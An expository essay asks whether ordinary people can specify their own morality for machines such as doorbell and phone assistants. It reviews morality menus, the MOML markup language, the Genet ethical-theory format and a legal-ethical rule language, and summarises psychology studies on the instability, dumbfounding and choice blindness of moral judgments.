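# Can Ordinary People Be Expected to Write Formal Specifications of Their Own Morality?

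## What would it mean to write down one's morality for a machine?

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how machines should behave in moral situations and how engineers can build in that behaviour. The manufacturer decides this for most machines. Some designers propose that owners decide instead, by stating their own moral views in a form the machine can carry out. This would give a new kind of writing task to people who have studied neither programming nor ethics.

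A household assistant that answers the door and the telephone is a convenient example because most of its parts are already on sale. Amazon's Alexa+ Greetings connects its voice assistant to a Ring video doorbell. When someone presses the button, the software uses the camera image to identify the type of visitor by their clothing and what they are carrying or doing. It then asks why they have come and replies for the owner. The owner can tell it, for example, to have weekend parcels left by the back door and to turn salespeople away politely. According to Google's *Screen your calls before you answer them*, a Pixel phone can answer a call, ask who is calling and why, and show the owner a live transcript. Some Pixels now place calls as well. Oberoi (2026), in *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like*, describes an early preview for paying subscribers in the United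 States, in which Google's assistant Gemini calls a restaurant or shop and handles the whole conversation.

Such an assistant might answer the door and the telephone for a woman who is lying down with a headache. A salesman rings the bell. A neighbour comes for a parcel that went to the wrong house. Her mother telephones to ask whether she is in, and an hour later her brother, who has not spoken to her for two years, asks the same thing at the door. Each of them needs an answer within a second or two. She would want to give each a different one, and she might have trouble explaining why. The answers depend partly on whether it is all right to tell her mother that she is out, to save her worrying, and whether her brother deserves the truth or only civility.

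The wording of products already on sale contains answers to questions like these. If the owner taps "I'll call you back" during a screened call, Google's assistant tells the caller, "They can't talk right now, but they'll give you a call later." The woman with the headache could talk but would rather not, so some people would call the sentence a courtesy and others a small lie. Its second half also makes a promise on her behalf. When friends drop by while the owner is busy, Amazon suggests that the assistant offer to let the owner know they stopped by. The offer contains nothing false, but a friend may well leave thinking that nobody was home. An owner who believes that misleading people is as bad as lying to them would not want the assistant to do this for her. Amazon also designs the replies not to reveal whether anyone is home, which is a sensible precaution against burglars but less kind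 to an anxious mother.

### Why ask the owner?

Honesty in a machine is a design choice, so someone has to decide when a machine may lie. Oliver Bendel, who teaches machine ethics at a Swiss business school, showed this by building two chatbots. Goodbot responds to its users' emotions, and Liebot, built three years later, lies systematically. The Decoder's *The chatbot dilemma* reports that he wanted to show that machines can lie.

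A machine's maker usually fixes its morality in programmed rules. Robophilosophy's *Development of a Morality Menu* describes Bendel's alternative, in which owners transfer their own morality to the machine, which then behaves as they would. They do this through a morality menu, a screen of rules that they turn on or off with sliders. Robophilosophy's *The Birth of the Morality Menu* mentions two design studies, one of them for a telephone voicebot. In *Fundamentals of a new Markup Language*, a bachelor's thesis from the same school, Giller (2020) proposes a written document for the same purpose. Giller's reason is that morality is not universal, so we cannot impose a single set of rules on every machine.

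Giller's premise is stronger than the argument needs. Someone who believes in one true morality can still accept that decent, thoughtful people disagree about what it requires, and that disagreement is enough to cause problems for a single rule set. White lies are an example. Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to hold to high standards of honesty, and it acknowledges in the same passage that there is moral uncertainty and disagreement. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger thezvi describes keeping a strict personal code of honesty and grants that many good people tell white lies more liberally. When a maker picks one side of such a dispute, owners on the other side get a machine that acts on their behalf in ways they would not act themselves.

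Scale makes this worse. A butler with odd ideas about honesty affects one household, but one company's choice of words can reach a great many. Alexa+ had tens of millions of customers by January 2026, according to Amazon's *CES 2026* (2026), though far from all of them have a compatible doorbell.

A good objection to giving owners the whole job is that the people their machines deal with have interests too. Oberoi reports that when Gemini calls a business, it introduces itself as an AI assistant calling for someone else. In the sample dialogue reproduced in Droid Life's *Your Pixel 11 and Gemini are Going to Make Calls for You* (2026), it also gives the owner's first name and initial. An owner might prefer it to pass for a human secretary, but the pizzeria employee who answers has good reason to be glad that Google decided otherwise, and it would be strange to say that Google had wronged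 the owner.

So any workable version leaves some rules with the maker. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, already does this. Its April edition separates instructions that a user can override only explicitly from "guidelines" that context can also override. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. OpenAI treats as many instructions as it can as guidelines, partly to avoid being paternalistic. The October edition contrasts such defaults with root-level rules, which users cannot override. Owner-written ethics covers what the maker leaves open. People will argue about how much that should be, but it surely includes what the assistant tells the owner's mother about a headache.

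### The basic terms

A moral preference is a person's view of how they, or a machine acting for them, ought to behave when right and wrong are at stake. Wanting nobody to lie to one's mother is a moral preference, while wanting parcels left by the side door is not. Some preferences are harder to classify. Amazon mentions owners who have the assistant direct delivery drivers to water and snacks, which could be housekeeping or kindness depending on the owner.

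A specification is a written statement of required behaviour, precise enough that someone could check a machine against it. "Be considerate to visitors", as an instruction to an assistant that answers the door, expresses a moral preference but is not a specification, because two people could watch the same doorbell recording and disagree about whether the assistant complied. "Never tell a visitor that I am out when I am in" comes much closer, but it leaves open whether the assistant may let a visitor draw the wrong conclusion from a true statement.

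Most proposals ask for the specification in a formal language, meaning one with fixed rules of form and meaning. Two kinds matter here. In a programming language the author gives the computer steps to perform. In a markup language the author labels pieces of content and leaves it to other software to act on the labels. Here is the polite refusal of a salesperson in each, in notation invented for the purpose:

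```
if visitor == "salesperson":
    say("No, thank you.")
```

```
<rule visitor="salesperson" tone="polite">decline</rule>
```

The first two lines are a small program. A computer that can recognise a salesperson will say exactly those three words. The last line is markup, and it has the parts that Robophilosophy's *A Markup Language for Moral Machines* lists: a tag ("rule"), attributes ("visitor" and "tone") and their values ("salesperson" and "polite"). It looks easier to write, partly because another program has to settle what declining politely sounds like. Both versions also depend on who counts as a salesperson. If one manufacturer includes charity collectors and another does not, the same file will make their machines behave differently. A controlled vocabulary, an agreed list of defined terms that every author and machine shares, would prevent this. Giller leaves creating one to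 future work.

A schema is the grammar that software uses to check a marked-up document. Suppose the schema for the line above requires every rule to name a visitor from a given list. The software will then reject a file with "salesprson" in it, but it will pass a file in which the owner wrote "admit" and meant "decline", because that file is grammatical. Giller claims that anyone can write and validate such documents with his schema, but this validation checks only the form, not whether authors have written what they meant.

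A default is what the machine does where the author has said nothing. Every real assistant has defaults, since no owner foresees every visitor. Amazon supplies pre-set greetings for common situations, such as asking a courier to put a parcel out of sight. According to Ring's *Alexa+ Greetings*, the assistant asks general visitors for more information to find out whether the visit needs the owner's attention. It responds according to the owner's instructions, "if any". If the owner has given none, Amazon decides how the assistant treats visitors.

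An ordinary person here means someone with no training in programming or moral philosophy, regardless of their intelligence or goodness. The definition includes surgeons and bus drivers, as well as people who read with difficulty or have no patience with settings screens. It excludes software engineers and professors of ethics, though they might also find the task hard.

### What "reasonably expected" requires

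"Expect" can mean to predict, as when we expect rain, or to demand, as when we expect guests to wipe their feet. Someone who says that ordinary people can be expected to specify their morality is predicting that they would succeed and also claiming that it is fair to ask them. It could be unfair to ask even if they would succeed. The four tests below cover both meanings. They were made for this question and do not come from any published standard, so readers are free to draw the lines elsewhere.

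#### Competence

The test of competence is whether most of the people who would own the machine, not just the keen ones who volunteer for trials, could instruct it after modest teaching, meaning a tutorial or an afternoon's lesson rather than a course. Telling a doorbell that couriers should leave parcels behind the house passes easily, since it takes five seconds and no teaching. The rule can still fail on fidelity, because it may not do what the owner intended. TecnoAndroid's *Alexa Plus ora nei Citofoni Ring*, an Italian article on the feature, gives the example of a friend who calls round after work and is sent to the back porch because the software takes them for a delivery worker.

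#### Burden

The effort of specifying one's morality should be in proportion to what is at stake. That effort includes learning the language, writing the rules, testing them and revising them whenever the owner's life changes. An evening's work might be reasonable for a robot that will look after a frail parent but absurd for one that vacuums the hall. Low burden does not guarantee competence. Suppose a complete moral specification fits in ten lines and needs changing once a year. The burden is trivial for anyone who can write those lines, but if nine owners in ten cannot produce a file that runs, the language still fails on competence.

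#### Fidelity

The natural way to check whether a specification does what its author meant is to show the author what the machine did, case by case, and ask whether they approve. Having the machine repeat its rules is a weaker check. Amazon lets owners ask the assistant what their greeting instructions are, but the reply shows only how the instructions are worded. The doorbell recordings are better evidence, but they are available only after the visitor has left. Simply counting approved cases can also mislead. An assistant that handles ninety-eight callers correctly but tells a violent man that his ex-wife is at home has not done well, whoever is responsible for the mistake. Fidelity also depends on what the author approves of, which may be wrong, so a bigot's specification can be entirely faithful.

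A specification can have high fidelity and still fail on burden. Suppose that the woman with the headache writes two hundred rules, with separate entries for each relative, each neighbour and each time of day, and keeps correcting them until the assistant behaves exactly as she would. This takes her several weekends, and she has to reopen the file whenever she quarrels with somebody.

#### Fallback

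Some owners will be too ill, old or busy to write a specification, and others will object to the exercise, as they are entitled to. At a minimum, the machine must behave tolerably for them by default. It would be better if they could also change a default that offends them without writing a specification, perhaps by complaining when the machine acts on it.

A language could do well on the first three tests and still fail this one. Most owners might learn it in an hour, find the hour well spent and like the results, but if the assistant won't start without a completed file, the remaining owners have bought a useless machine. The Ring doorbell has the opposite profile. It meets the minimum because it works from the first day for someone who has never given it an instruction, but Amazon chose how it behaves. An owner who would have chosen much the same loses nothing. An owner who cannot bear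 to mislead a friend has an assistant that may do it for her, and she may not find out until the friend mentions it.

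## Which languages and menus have been proposed for the purpose?

Oliver Bendel and his students at the FHNW School of Business in Switzerland have worked since 2018 on ways for owners to set a machine's morality, first with a menu and then with a markup language. Most accounts of this work appear on Robophilosophy, a website Bendel founded, so they come from a proponent. Students did most of the building in projects and bachelor's theses lasting a few months, so it would be unfair to expect large user trials.

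### The morality menu

The menu's history begins with LADYBIRD, a robot vacuum cleaner that Bendel designed in 2014 to spare certain insects on the floor. In 2017 three students of business informatics built a small version from ready-made modules. According to *Das LADYBIRD-Projekt* (Bendel, 2019), it could recognise ladybirds or similar objects and stopped work when one was present. The students could program, and they specified the robot's morality by adapting a decision tree and writing its rules in Java.

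At one event, a woman in the audience objected to sparing ladybirds, describing them as little monsters that descend on the world and destroy it. Bendel replies that some species do threaten plants and animals but most are useful or harmless, and that the project is about the principle anyway. He also mentions giving the user some control, through either a kill button for particular animals or a menu for adjusting the vacuum cleaner's morality.

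In 2018 he designed two such menus, one for LADYBIRD and one for a telephone assistant like Google Duplex, which calls businesses to make bookings. *The Morality Menu as a Model for Siri?* describes a slider in the telephone version that sets whether the assistant sounds humanlike or machine-like. This setting matters mostly to the person who answers the call. Both menus were design studies, sketches of how a product could look and work.

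The first working menu was in MOBO, a chatbot that three students built between June 2019 and January 2020. The user enters some personal information and then turns nine rules of conduct on or off. According to Robophilosophy, the user can decide, for example, whether MOBO pays compliments, shows prejudice in its answers, or threatens the user. MOBO can also address the user formally or informally.

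The students wrote MOBO's rules, and the user only chooses among them. This requires little more than reading the screen and moving a slider. The user also has to know what the students meant by a word such as "prejudice", since someone who thinks it means insults may switch off something that the students understood as stereotypes. A menu like this should pass the test of competence for most people, though no published summary of MOBO reports that anyone checked.

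Its weakness is its limited range. Nine on-off switches allow 2⁹, or 512, settings, but all of them answer the same nine questions, and a user who cares most about a tenth has no way to express it. The woman with the headache might also need different settings for different people. If her telephone assistant had a switch for white lies, she would want it on for her mother and possibly off for her brother. With a separate switch for each person, nine rules and ten acquaintances would require ninety switches.

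This makes an early claim for the menu hard to believe. In the abstract of a conference talk, *The Morality Menu Project* (2020), Bendel wrote that the machine acts as its owners would act, "in detail". The abstract of Bendel's peer-reviewed paper, *The morality menu project* (2020), makes a more careful claim, which is compatible with a menu of nine switches. There, Bendel wrote that owners replicate their own moral preferences onto a machine, and that the menu "could be a valuable extension for certain moral machines".

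In 2022 another student, Marc Heimann, developed a menu for Lio, a care robot made by the Swiss company F&P Robotics. *The CARE-MOMO Project* (Robophilosophy, 2022) explains that the person receiving care uses sliders to choose how the robot treats them. This is easier than it may seem, because a patient is the best authority on whether the robot should be formal with her, and nobody else has much reason to object. MOBO's user is in the same position, because the chatbot talks to the person who set it. The owner of the telephone assistant, however, has to decide how a machine treats other people, which requires a view about what those people deserve. Success with Lio would therefore be only weak evidence that owners can instruct an assistant that deals with other people.

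Even that evidence is missing so far. *A CARE-MOMO for Lio* (2022) states that the sliders support patients' autonomy and ensure their well-being, but it is a project announcement written before the team had presented its results to the company, and it describes no trial with patients. The nearest thing to a mass-market morality menu is the set of sliders Apple gave Siri in summer 2026 for the pace and expressivity of its voice. Bendel's site points out the resemblance, which may be a coincidence, without claiming any influence. Apple's sliders change how Siri sounds but don't let a user decide whether it may mislead anyone.

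### A markup language for morality

Each menu controls one machine, so someone with a robot vacuum cleaner, a care robot and a telephone assistant would have to set three menus, which might use similar words for different rules. If all three machines could read the same file, the owner would need to write it only once. Bendel first proposed such a format, the Morality Markup Language or MOML, in an article about the menu. *A Morality Markup Language* (2020) recounts that one student project examined whether existing languages would do, and that a bachelor's thesis was then meant to work out the basic structure and commands of a new one.

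Alessandro Spadola compared HTML, which structures web pages, SSML, which adapts synthetic voices, and AIML, which developers use for chatbots. In his management summary, printed in *HTML, SSML, AIML* (2020), he concludes that none of them offers a simple way to transmit morality, and that simplicity is a key factor in markup languages. An author can convey something moral with the existing languages only through what people see and hear, which takes extra effort and a knowledge of human perception. For example, an owner could use SSML to slow the assistant's voice for a frail visitor. The visitor might hear this as kindness or condescension, and the file would not record which the owner intended.

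Spadola infers that there is room for a new language. His comparison supports only the narrower claim that three languages designed for other purposes work badly for this one. A new language could be just as awkward if the awkwardness comes mainly from morality rather than from the tags.

Simon Giller then designed one to encode moral attitudes in a form that both humans and machines can understand, and to give designers a standard way of defining a machine's moral settings. He says no such standard existed. He reviewed the literature, analysed excerpts of MOML, developed an XML schema from them and tried it in a test scenario. The claim that anyone can write such documents comes from his summary, which *The CARE-MOMO Project* reproduces.

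If "anyone" means any person regardless of training, this is a large claim, and the summary mentions no untrained person who tried. Giller may only have meant that the schema is available to whoever wants to use it. He may not have expected owners to type XML, because MOML adopts the idea of the menu, and in his summary people define their rules in the menu and transfer them to the machine. Software could then write the file, as it writes the HTML for most people who publish on the web. The owner would need to know no more than MOBO's user does, but would also be limited to the choices the menu offers.

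MOML seems to have gone no further. Robophilosophy announced that a paper with the results would appear the following year, but a recent list on the site of concepts that Bendel introduced or shaped includes the morality menu and not the markup language. His group has turned to what it calls moral prompt engineering, giving a language model its rules of conduct in ordinary sentences. For a school chatbot called Miss Tammy, Myriam Rellstab collected netiquettes, online communities' written rules of politeness, and had the model follow them.

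### The ladybird rule as a file

The rule "do not vacuum up ladybirds" is short enough to show what writing such a file would involve. The fragment below illustrates this with invented tags and attributes rather than actual MOML.

```
<rules>
  <rule insect="ladybird" action="pause" minutes="10"/>
</rules>
```

The owner wants the robot to stop for ten minutes when it detects a ladybird, so that the insect has time to leave. To write this, the owner must know that every value needs quotation marks, that a slash closes the tag, and which names the robot's software understands. The schema contains those names. Here is the part of it, also invented, that lists the insects a rule may mention:

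```
<xs:attribute name="insect" use="required">
  <xs:simpleType>
    <xs:restriction base="xs:string">
      <xs:enumeration value="ladybird"/>
      <xs:enumeration value="bee"/>
    </xs:restriction>
  </xs:simpleType>
</xs:attribute>
```

Suppose the schema also allows two actions, "pause" and "continue", and requires a whole number of minutes. Software could then check an owner's file with these results:

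| What the owner writes | Result of the check | Effect on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| `insect="ladybrid"` | Error: not on the list | No rule until the owner corrects the spelling |
| `minutes="ten"` | Error: not a whole number | No rule until the owner types 10 |
| `insect="moth"` | Error: not on the list | The owner cannot protect moths |
| `action="continue"` | No error | It vacuums up the ladybird |
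| `minutes="1"` | No error | It may start again before the ladybird has gone |
| No rule about bees | No error | It treats bees as the manufacturer decided |

The first two errors help the owner, but the third rejects a word that the owner spelled correctly and meant, because whoever wrote the schema didn't think of moths. The remaining three files are all valid. However, the fourth does the opposite of what its author wants, and the fifth would probably look fine to anyone who had never watched a ladybird cross a carpet.

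A schema can also catch some contradictions. For instance, its designer can make it reject two rules about the same insect. It won't detect that "spare ladybirds" conflicts with "vacuum up anything that bites", because that conflict depends on the fact that some ladybirds bite. It also can't check whether the robot's sensors are good enough to carry out the rule. The 2017 prototype reacted to ladybirds "or similar objects", so a red button on the carpet might have stopped it too.

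An owner could write a broader rule instead of listing species. Bendel's *LADYBIRD* describes a vacuum cleaner that spares beneficial insects, and `insect="beneficial"` would cover ladybirds, bees and many others. Somebody would still have to decide which insects are beneficial. Bendel and the woman who called ladybirds monsters would draw up different lists, and the robot would follow whichever its maker installed.

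### Moral theories as templates

Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, propose storing a moral theory instead of a complete list of someone's moral values. They estimate that the list could take up gigabytes, while a theory from which a machine can work out particular cases fits into a few kilobytes. Their format, Genet (short for General Ethical Theory), stores such theories in XML.

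Genet has three layers. The top layer defines what any moral theory must contain, such as its principles and whether it judges actions or their consequences. The middle layer contains four ready-made theories. Utilitarianism aims to satisfy everybody's preferences, and egoism only the agent's own. Christian divine command theory follows the Ten Commandments. Kantianism requires people to act in ways they could want everyone to act, and never to treat others merely as means. The bottom layer is one person's or company's version of a theory, with the settings that the theory leaves open. These include two percentages that set how far drink, drugs or outside events such as a bereavement may affect people before their requests count for less.

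Each principle is a single line. This is the commandment against killing in the sample file for a railway company:

```
<principle morality="false" subject="patients" specification="kill"/>
```

The value "false" marks the action as wrong, and "patients" are all those other than the agent who deserve moral consideration. Whether a user may change the principles depends on the theory. A utilitarian can delete principles but not add any, a Christian can add but not delete, and a Kantian can do neither. The Christian list merges the first four commandments into a rule against blasphemy, so someone who wants a machine to rest on Sundays would have to add that principle.

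The ladybird rule fits badly into this format. Three of the four theories extend moral consideration only to humans, and users cannot change that setting, so the many utilitarians who care about insects could not say so without a new base theory. Animals do count under divine command theory, so the line about killing would protect ladybirds, assuming the machine classes vacuuming one up as killing it. But it would also protect flies and clothes moths, and Genet allows no exceptions to a principle. Rautenbach and Keet fear that one exception will lead to another: if a lie is acceptable to save a life, someone will want to allow it to prevent serious harm, and then to spare a person embarrassment. Philosophers do worry about this, but many people think the purpose of a white lie is to spare someone embarrassment.

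To test the format, Rautenbach and Keet applied all four theories to three cases. In one of them, Mia, an alcoholic who cannot look after herself because of an injury, is very drunk and asks her care robot for another drink. If Mia's file describes her as an egoist, the robot refuses, because the drink would harm her and she is too drunk for her request to count. If the file describes her as a Kantian, the robot brings the drink, because refusing would override her own judgement. The Ten Commandments don't settle the matter, so the robot does whatever its maker chose.

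The Kantian result is odd given the file behind it. The file sets a limit of 50 per cent for the influence of alcohol, and the egoist version of the case supposes that Mia is 85 per cent drunk, but the Kantian argument does not use the limit. Rautenbach and Keet let the machine's designer decide how to use such numbers in the reasoning. That is reasonable for a storage format, but an owner who had typed in 50 would expect it to make a difference.

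In another case, a smart home detects that a family's teenage daughter is smoking marijuana in a state where it is illegal. The machine represents the family as a whole. It tells the parents if the family is egoist and informs the police under each of the other three theories. For a utilitarian family, the reasoning is that the public's safety outweighs the harm to one household. Some parents who think of themselves as utilitarians would be appalled to learn of the drug use from the police, and nobody asked any parents. The cases show that different files lead to different decisions, as Rautenbach and Keet intended, but not that the owners of those files would approve of the decisions.

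No machine made these decisions either. Rautenbach and Keet describe Genet as a "static modelling definition only" and constructed the arguments themselves to illustrate how a future machine might reason.

Users are supposed to write their own Genet files by picking a theory whose purpose they agree with and adjusting it. That takes some knowledge of moral philosophy, or at least the ability to recognise one's own views under a name like "Kantianism". Rautenbach and Keet suggest that the layers could guide people by elimination. In their example, someone cares more about intentions than consequences, which rules out utilitarianism and egoism, and doesn't believe in God, which leaves Kantianism out of the four theories. But that person may still share few of Kant's opinions. An atheist who judges people by their intentions and readily tells kind lies would end up with Kantianism, even though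 Kant forbade lying. The list of possible extensions includes eliciting a user's own theory, and Seakgwa later ran a user test of a method for doing so.

Mistakes in such a file could be serious. Rautenbach and Keet point out that inverting one setting, whether the theory considers consequences, leads to four more deaths in the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. They conclude that designers should make it hard to change one's theory, partly because they think people's values rarely change. That precaution would also make it hard for an owner who realises a week later that the file is wrong to correct it.

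### A rule language for ethicists and lawyers

Another way to reduce mistakes is to have professionals write the rules. *Bridging Ethics and Law in AI Systems with a Structured Rule Language* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, presents a language that ethicists and lawyers could use to write rules without technical training. Each rule has a name, a type (ethical or legal), a priority and a requirement or permission. The writer can also state which of two conflicting rules takes precedence. Software translates the result into the formal logic that the computer needs.

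The example is a medical system that requests access to a patient's records. An ethical rule requires consent, and a legal rule permits access in an emergency. The researchers checked three situations, and the system gave the result they intended in each. It reported a violation when there was neither consent nor an emergency, classed the request as acceptable when there was consent, and allowed access in an emergency without consent.

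The abstract describes the language as easier to use and less error-prone than writing the formal logic directly. This claim rests on the researchers' own experience, because they wrote all the rules themselves, and they acknowledge that no lawyers or ethicists have tested the language. They want it to be simple enough for a graduate-level researcher or practitioner in ethics or law to use after brief training, but an ordinary owner would need something simpler. They expect even these trained users to need technical support at first, and suggest that a drag-and-drop editor might help.

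One line in the preprint suggests that the support would be welcome. It is supposed to say that consent comes first unless there is an emergency:

```
ConsentRequirement overrides DataDisclosure if "emergencySituation(patient)";
```

Taken literally, the printed rule means the reverse of what was intended. Consent overrides the permission to disclose if there is an emergency, so a doctor could not open the records of an unconscious patient, who cannot consent. The printed grammar has a word for "if" but none for "unless", although SLEEC, an earlier rule language for assistive robots that the preprint discusses, has one. Swapping the two names would have expressed the intended rule. Since the tests gave the right answers, the slip may affect only the printed example. The line is still valid in the language, and the people who wrote it had designed the language.

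## Do people know their own moral preferences well enough to state them?

Whoever wrote the reversed consent rule knew what it should say but made a mistake writing it down. An owner can also go wrong earlier, by not knowing what she wants a rule to say. Suppose the woman with the headache has to write a rule about what the assistant tells her brother. She may not have decided whether he deserves the truth. She may be certain that nobody should lie to him but unable to say why, and so not know whether the same applies to his wife. Or she may write that honesty matters to her above everything, then be annoyed when the assistant is honest with her mother.

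Each of these failures damages the file differently. An owner with no settled view records whatever she thinks that evening. An owner who has a view but can't put it into words can judge particular visitors, but can't state the general rule that would cover the next one. An owner whose stated view doesn't guide her judgments produces the worst file, because the file is complete and looks right to her. Psychologists have studied all three problems, though mostly in people who were ticking boxes or talking to an interviewer rather than instructing a machine.

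### Answers that change from one day to the next

An easy way to find out whether someone has a settled view is to ask them again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) did this with kidney transplants. They used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to recruit participants, who saw pairs of fictional patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. Participants made sixty choices in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions swapped and their details reordered so that participants would be less likely to recognise the pairs.

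In the larger of the two studies, the repeated pairs appeared twice per session, and the analysis covers the 52 people who answered at least half the questions. Almost everyone agreed on three easy pairs, and on average people repeated their own answer to these at least 99 per cent of the time. The other three pairs divided people. In one, the first patient would gain ten years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependant, while the second would gain twenty years, had waited three and had no dependants. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work afterwards. The choices split 53 to 47. The average participant gave their own more frequent answer 86 per cent of the time, so someone who saw this pair twenty times would have given the other answer two or three times.

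Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer to any of the six pairs. Some gave each answer to a difficult pair half the time, as they would by chance. Across both studies, Boerstler and colleagues report that answers to controversial cases changed roughly 10 to 18 per cent of the time. They also cite an experiment by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in which 8 to 20 per cent of participants reversed their answer on whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

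People changed their answers more often when the decision was close. The researchers measured closeness by estimating from each person's choices how much weight they gave to each detail, then using those weights to score the two patients. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes, since on the pair described above, people took 13.7 seconds on average over answers that departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds over the rest. Some of the changes may reflect indifference, which is a kind of settled view, because someone who thinks two patients have equal claims can choose either without contradiction.

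A second analysis is harder to explain by indifference. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each session separately and used the models to predict choices for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person from different sessions made the same prediction for about 80 per cent of the pairs, compared with 73 per cent for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement comes from the fitting, because models of an imaginary participant who always followed the same rule agreed only 89 per cent of the time. Even allowing for that, models of the same person agreed only somewhat more often than models of different people.

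The samples were small and mostly American, and the participants' answers did not decide who received a kidney. An owner has also thought about her mother far more than most people have thought about transplant lists, so her views about her mother may be steadier. But people are stable in the easy cases, which a sensible default would probably get right without her. She needs to write rules for the contested cases, and if she wavers as much as these participants did, about one in seven of her answers would change on another day.

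### Judgments without reasons

In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) named the state of holding on to a moral judgment after running out of reasons for it. They interviewed about thirty undergraduates at the University of Virginia. The best-known part of the interview was a story about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy the sex, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. When students condemned this, the interviewer played devil's advocate and countered their reasons with details from the story. If a student objected that a child might have birth defects, for example, the interviewer pointed to the contraception.

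In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015), 20 per cent of the students approved of the siblings' behaviour at the start and 32 per cent at the end, leaving 68 per cent who still condemned it. Haidt reported that many people eventually say they can't explain their judgment and just know the behaviour is wrong. If most moral judgments were like this, owners could give verdicts but not principles, and a machine would have no basis for judging new cases.

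The evidence was thin for such a broad conclusion. In *Searching for Moral Dumbfounding* (2017), McHugh, McGann and colleagues pointed out that the original study had never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and that nobody had directly replicated it. Royzman's team raised a more basic doubt about whether the students believed the story. They asked 24 other students to rate, from 0 to 100, how believable it was that the siblings' night together would have no bad consequences for them or those close to them. The average rating was 20.

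They then ran a version of the interview with 28 students, of whom 21 condemned the siblings. None of the 21 changed their minds, and 15 agreed at some point with the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. By the original standard they were dumbfounded. Yet all 21 also said they could not believe the act would be harmless, which is a good reason to object. The interviewers pointed out this inconsistency to 17 of them, and all 17 accepted that they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Most said they had felt pressed to, or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if no harm would follow.

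In a third study, Royzman and colleagues counted only people who had no such reason. Of 53 students, 14 believed that the act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 still condemned the siblings. After the researchers interviewed these four about the inconsistency, only one maintained the judgment and could not or would not explain it.

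In *Reasons or Rationalisations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues object that four cases in 53 is significantly more than none, and that the number fell to one only because the researchers confronted people with their inconsistency and invited them to revise, which is also social pressure. They also argue that agreeing with a reason someone offers does not show that the judgment rests on it. So they ruled out dumbfounding only for participants who had also mentioned the reason in their own words, and in a second study they checked whether people applied harm-based reasons consistently in other situations. Few did, and dumbfounding reappeared. In two of the studies from 2017, McHugh and colleagues had found dumbfounding rates of 20 and 16 per cent, or 32 and 24 per cent counting bare declarations such as "it's just wrong".

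The rate therefore depends heavily on what counts as having a reason, but 68 per cent looks much too high. People may also find judgments about incest unusually hard to explain. According to *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of the field, stories built on disgust may exaggerate the problem. It cites a study of harmful acts in which only one of three moral principles left a majority of participants dumbfounded, with rates for the others as low as 19 per cent. An owner's rules for a doorbell are mostly about honesty, kindness and privacy, which should be easier to explain than a judgment about Julie and Mark.

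A machine can also carry out a rule without being given the reason for it. "Never lie to my brother" works just as well even if its author can't defend it. But if her brother's wife calls on his behalf, the author needs the reason to decide whether the rule was about him or about lying in general.

### Principles that do not guide judgment

People can also sincerely state a principle but judge cases on some other basis. *Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022) describes an example from research on praise and blame, which most people believe work, or should work, in the same way. But when people blame someone, they consider whether the person caused the harm, whether it was intentional and how bad it was, while when they praise someone, they look mainly at the motive. An owner who wrote a single rule for both, perhaps for a machine that supervises her children's homework,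 would probably dislike either how it praised them or how it blamed them.

Liu and colleagues criticise a proposal for software that would give moral advice based on principles its user has declared. They argue that people rarely operate on one stable, consistent moral system. Their paper is a commentary on other people's experiments, so it gives no figure for how often people's judgments differ from their stated principles.

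*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett et al., 2018) found a related gap in lay people's attitudes to utilitarianism. The theory requires its followers to care equally about everyone's welfare, and also to harm one person where that is the only way to save more. Moral philosophers who accepted one of these ideas tended to accept the other, but in the general public the two were independent. Someone who gives generously to famine relief may sound like a utilitarian and still be horrified by the rest of the theory. If she chose the utilitarian template in Rautenbach and Keet's format because of her giving, she would also get the reasoning that leads a smart home to report her daughter to the police.

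In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements from 1 to 9. Half the participants saw general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare before their personal integrity. The others saw issues from the Swedish news, such as whether governments should monitor e-mail to fight terrorism. Afterwards each person turned back to the first page, read three of the statements aloud and explained their ratings.

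Two of the three statements had been reversed since the participant rated them. The originals were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the page. When the participant folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off, uncovering the reversed statements underneath. The ratings stayed where they were, so someone who had strongly agreed that governments should be forbidden to read e-mail now appeared to have strongly agreed that governments should be permitted to.

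Participants corrected 47 per cent of the statements that had been secretly reversed, including cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. They could easily have corrected a reversal without spotting the trick, by saying they had misread the question. Yet 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one reversed statement as their own. Independent raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. By their unanimous judgment, 53 per cent of participants had argued at least once for the opposite of their earlier view.

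People missed 31 per cent of the reversals even when they had marked the very end of the scale. Those who described their moral opinions as strong noticed no more reversals than the rest, although politically active people noticed more when the statements concerned current issues.

Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that the participants had no settled views, because that would mean that about half the Swedish population had no articulated attitude to the most visible moral controversies of the day. People may also simply trust a form they have just filled in and try to make sense of it. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) used the same kind of trick with political statements in Argentina and found signs that the original view survives. People were less confident about the reversed answers even when they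 had not noticed the reversal, and their voting intentions did not change, in contrast to earlier results from Sweden.

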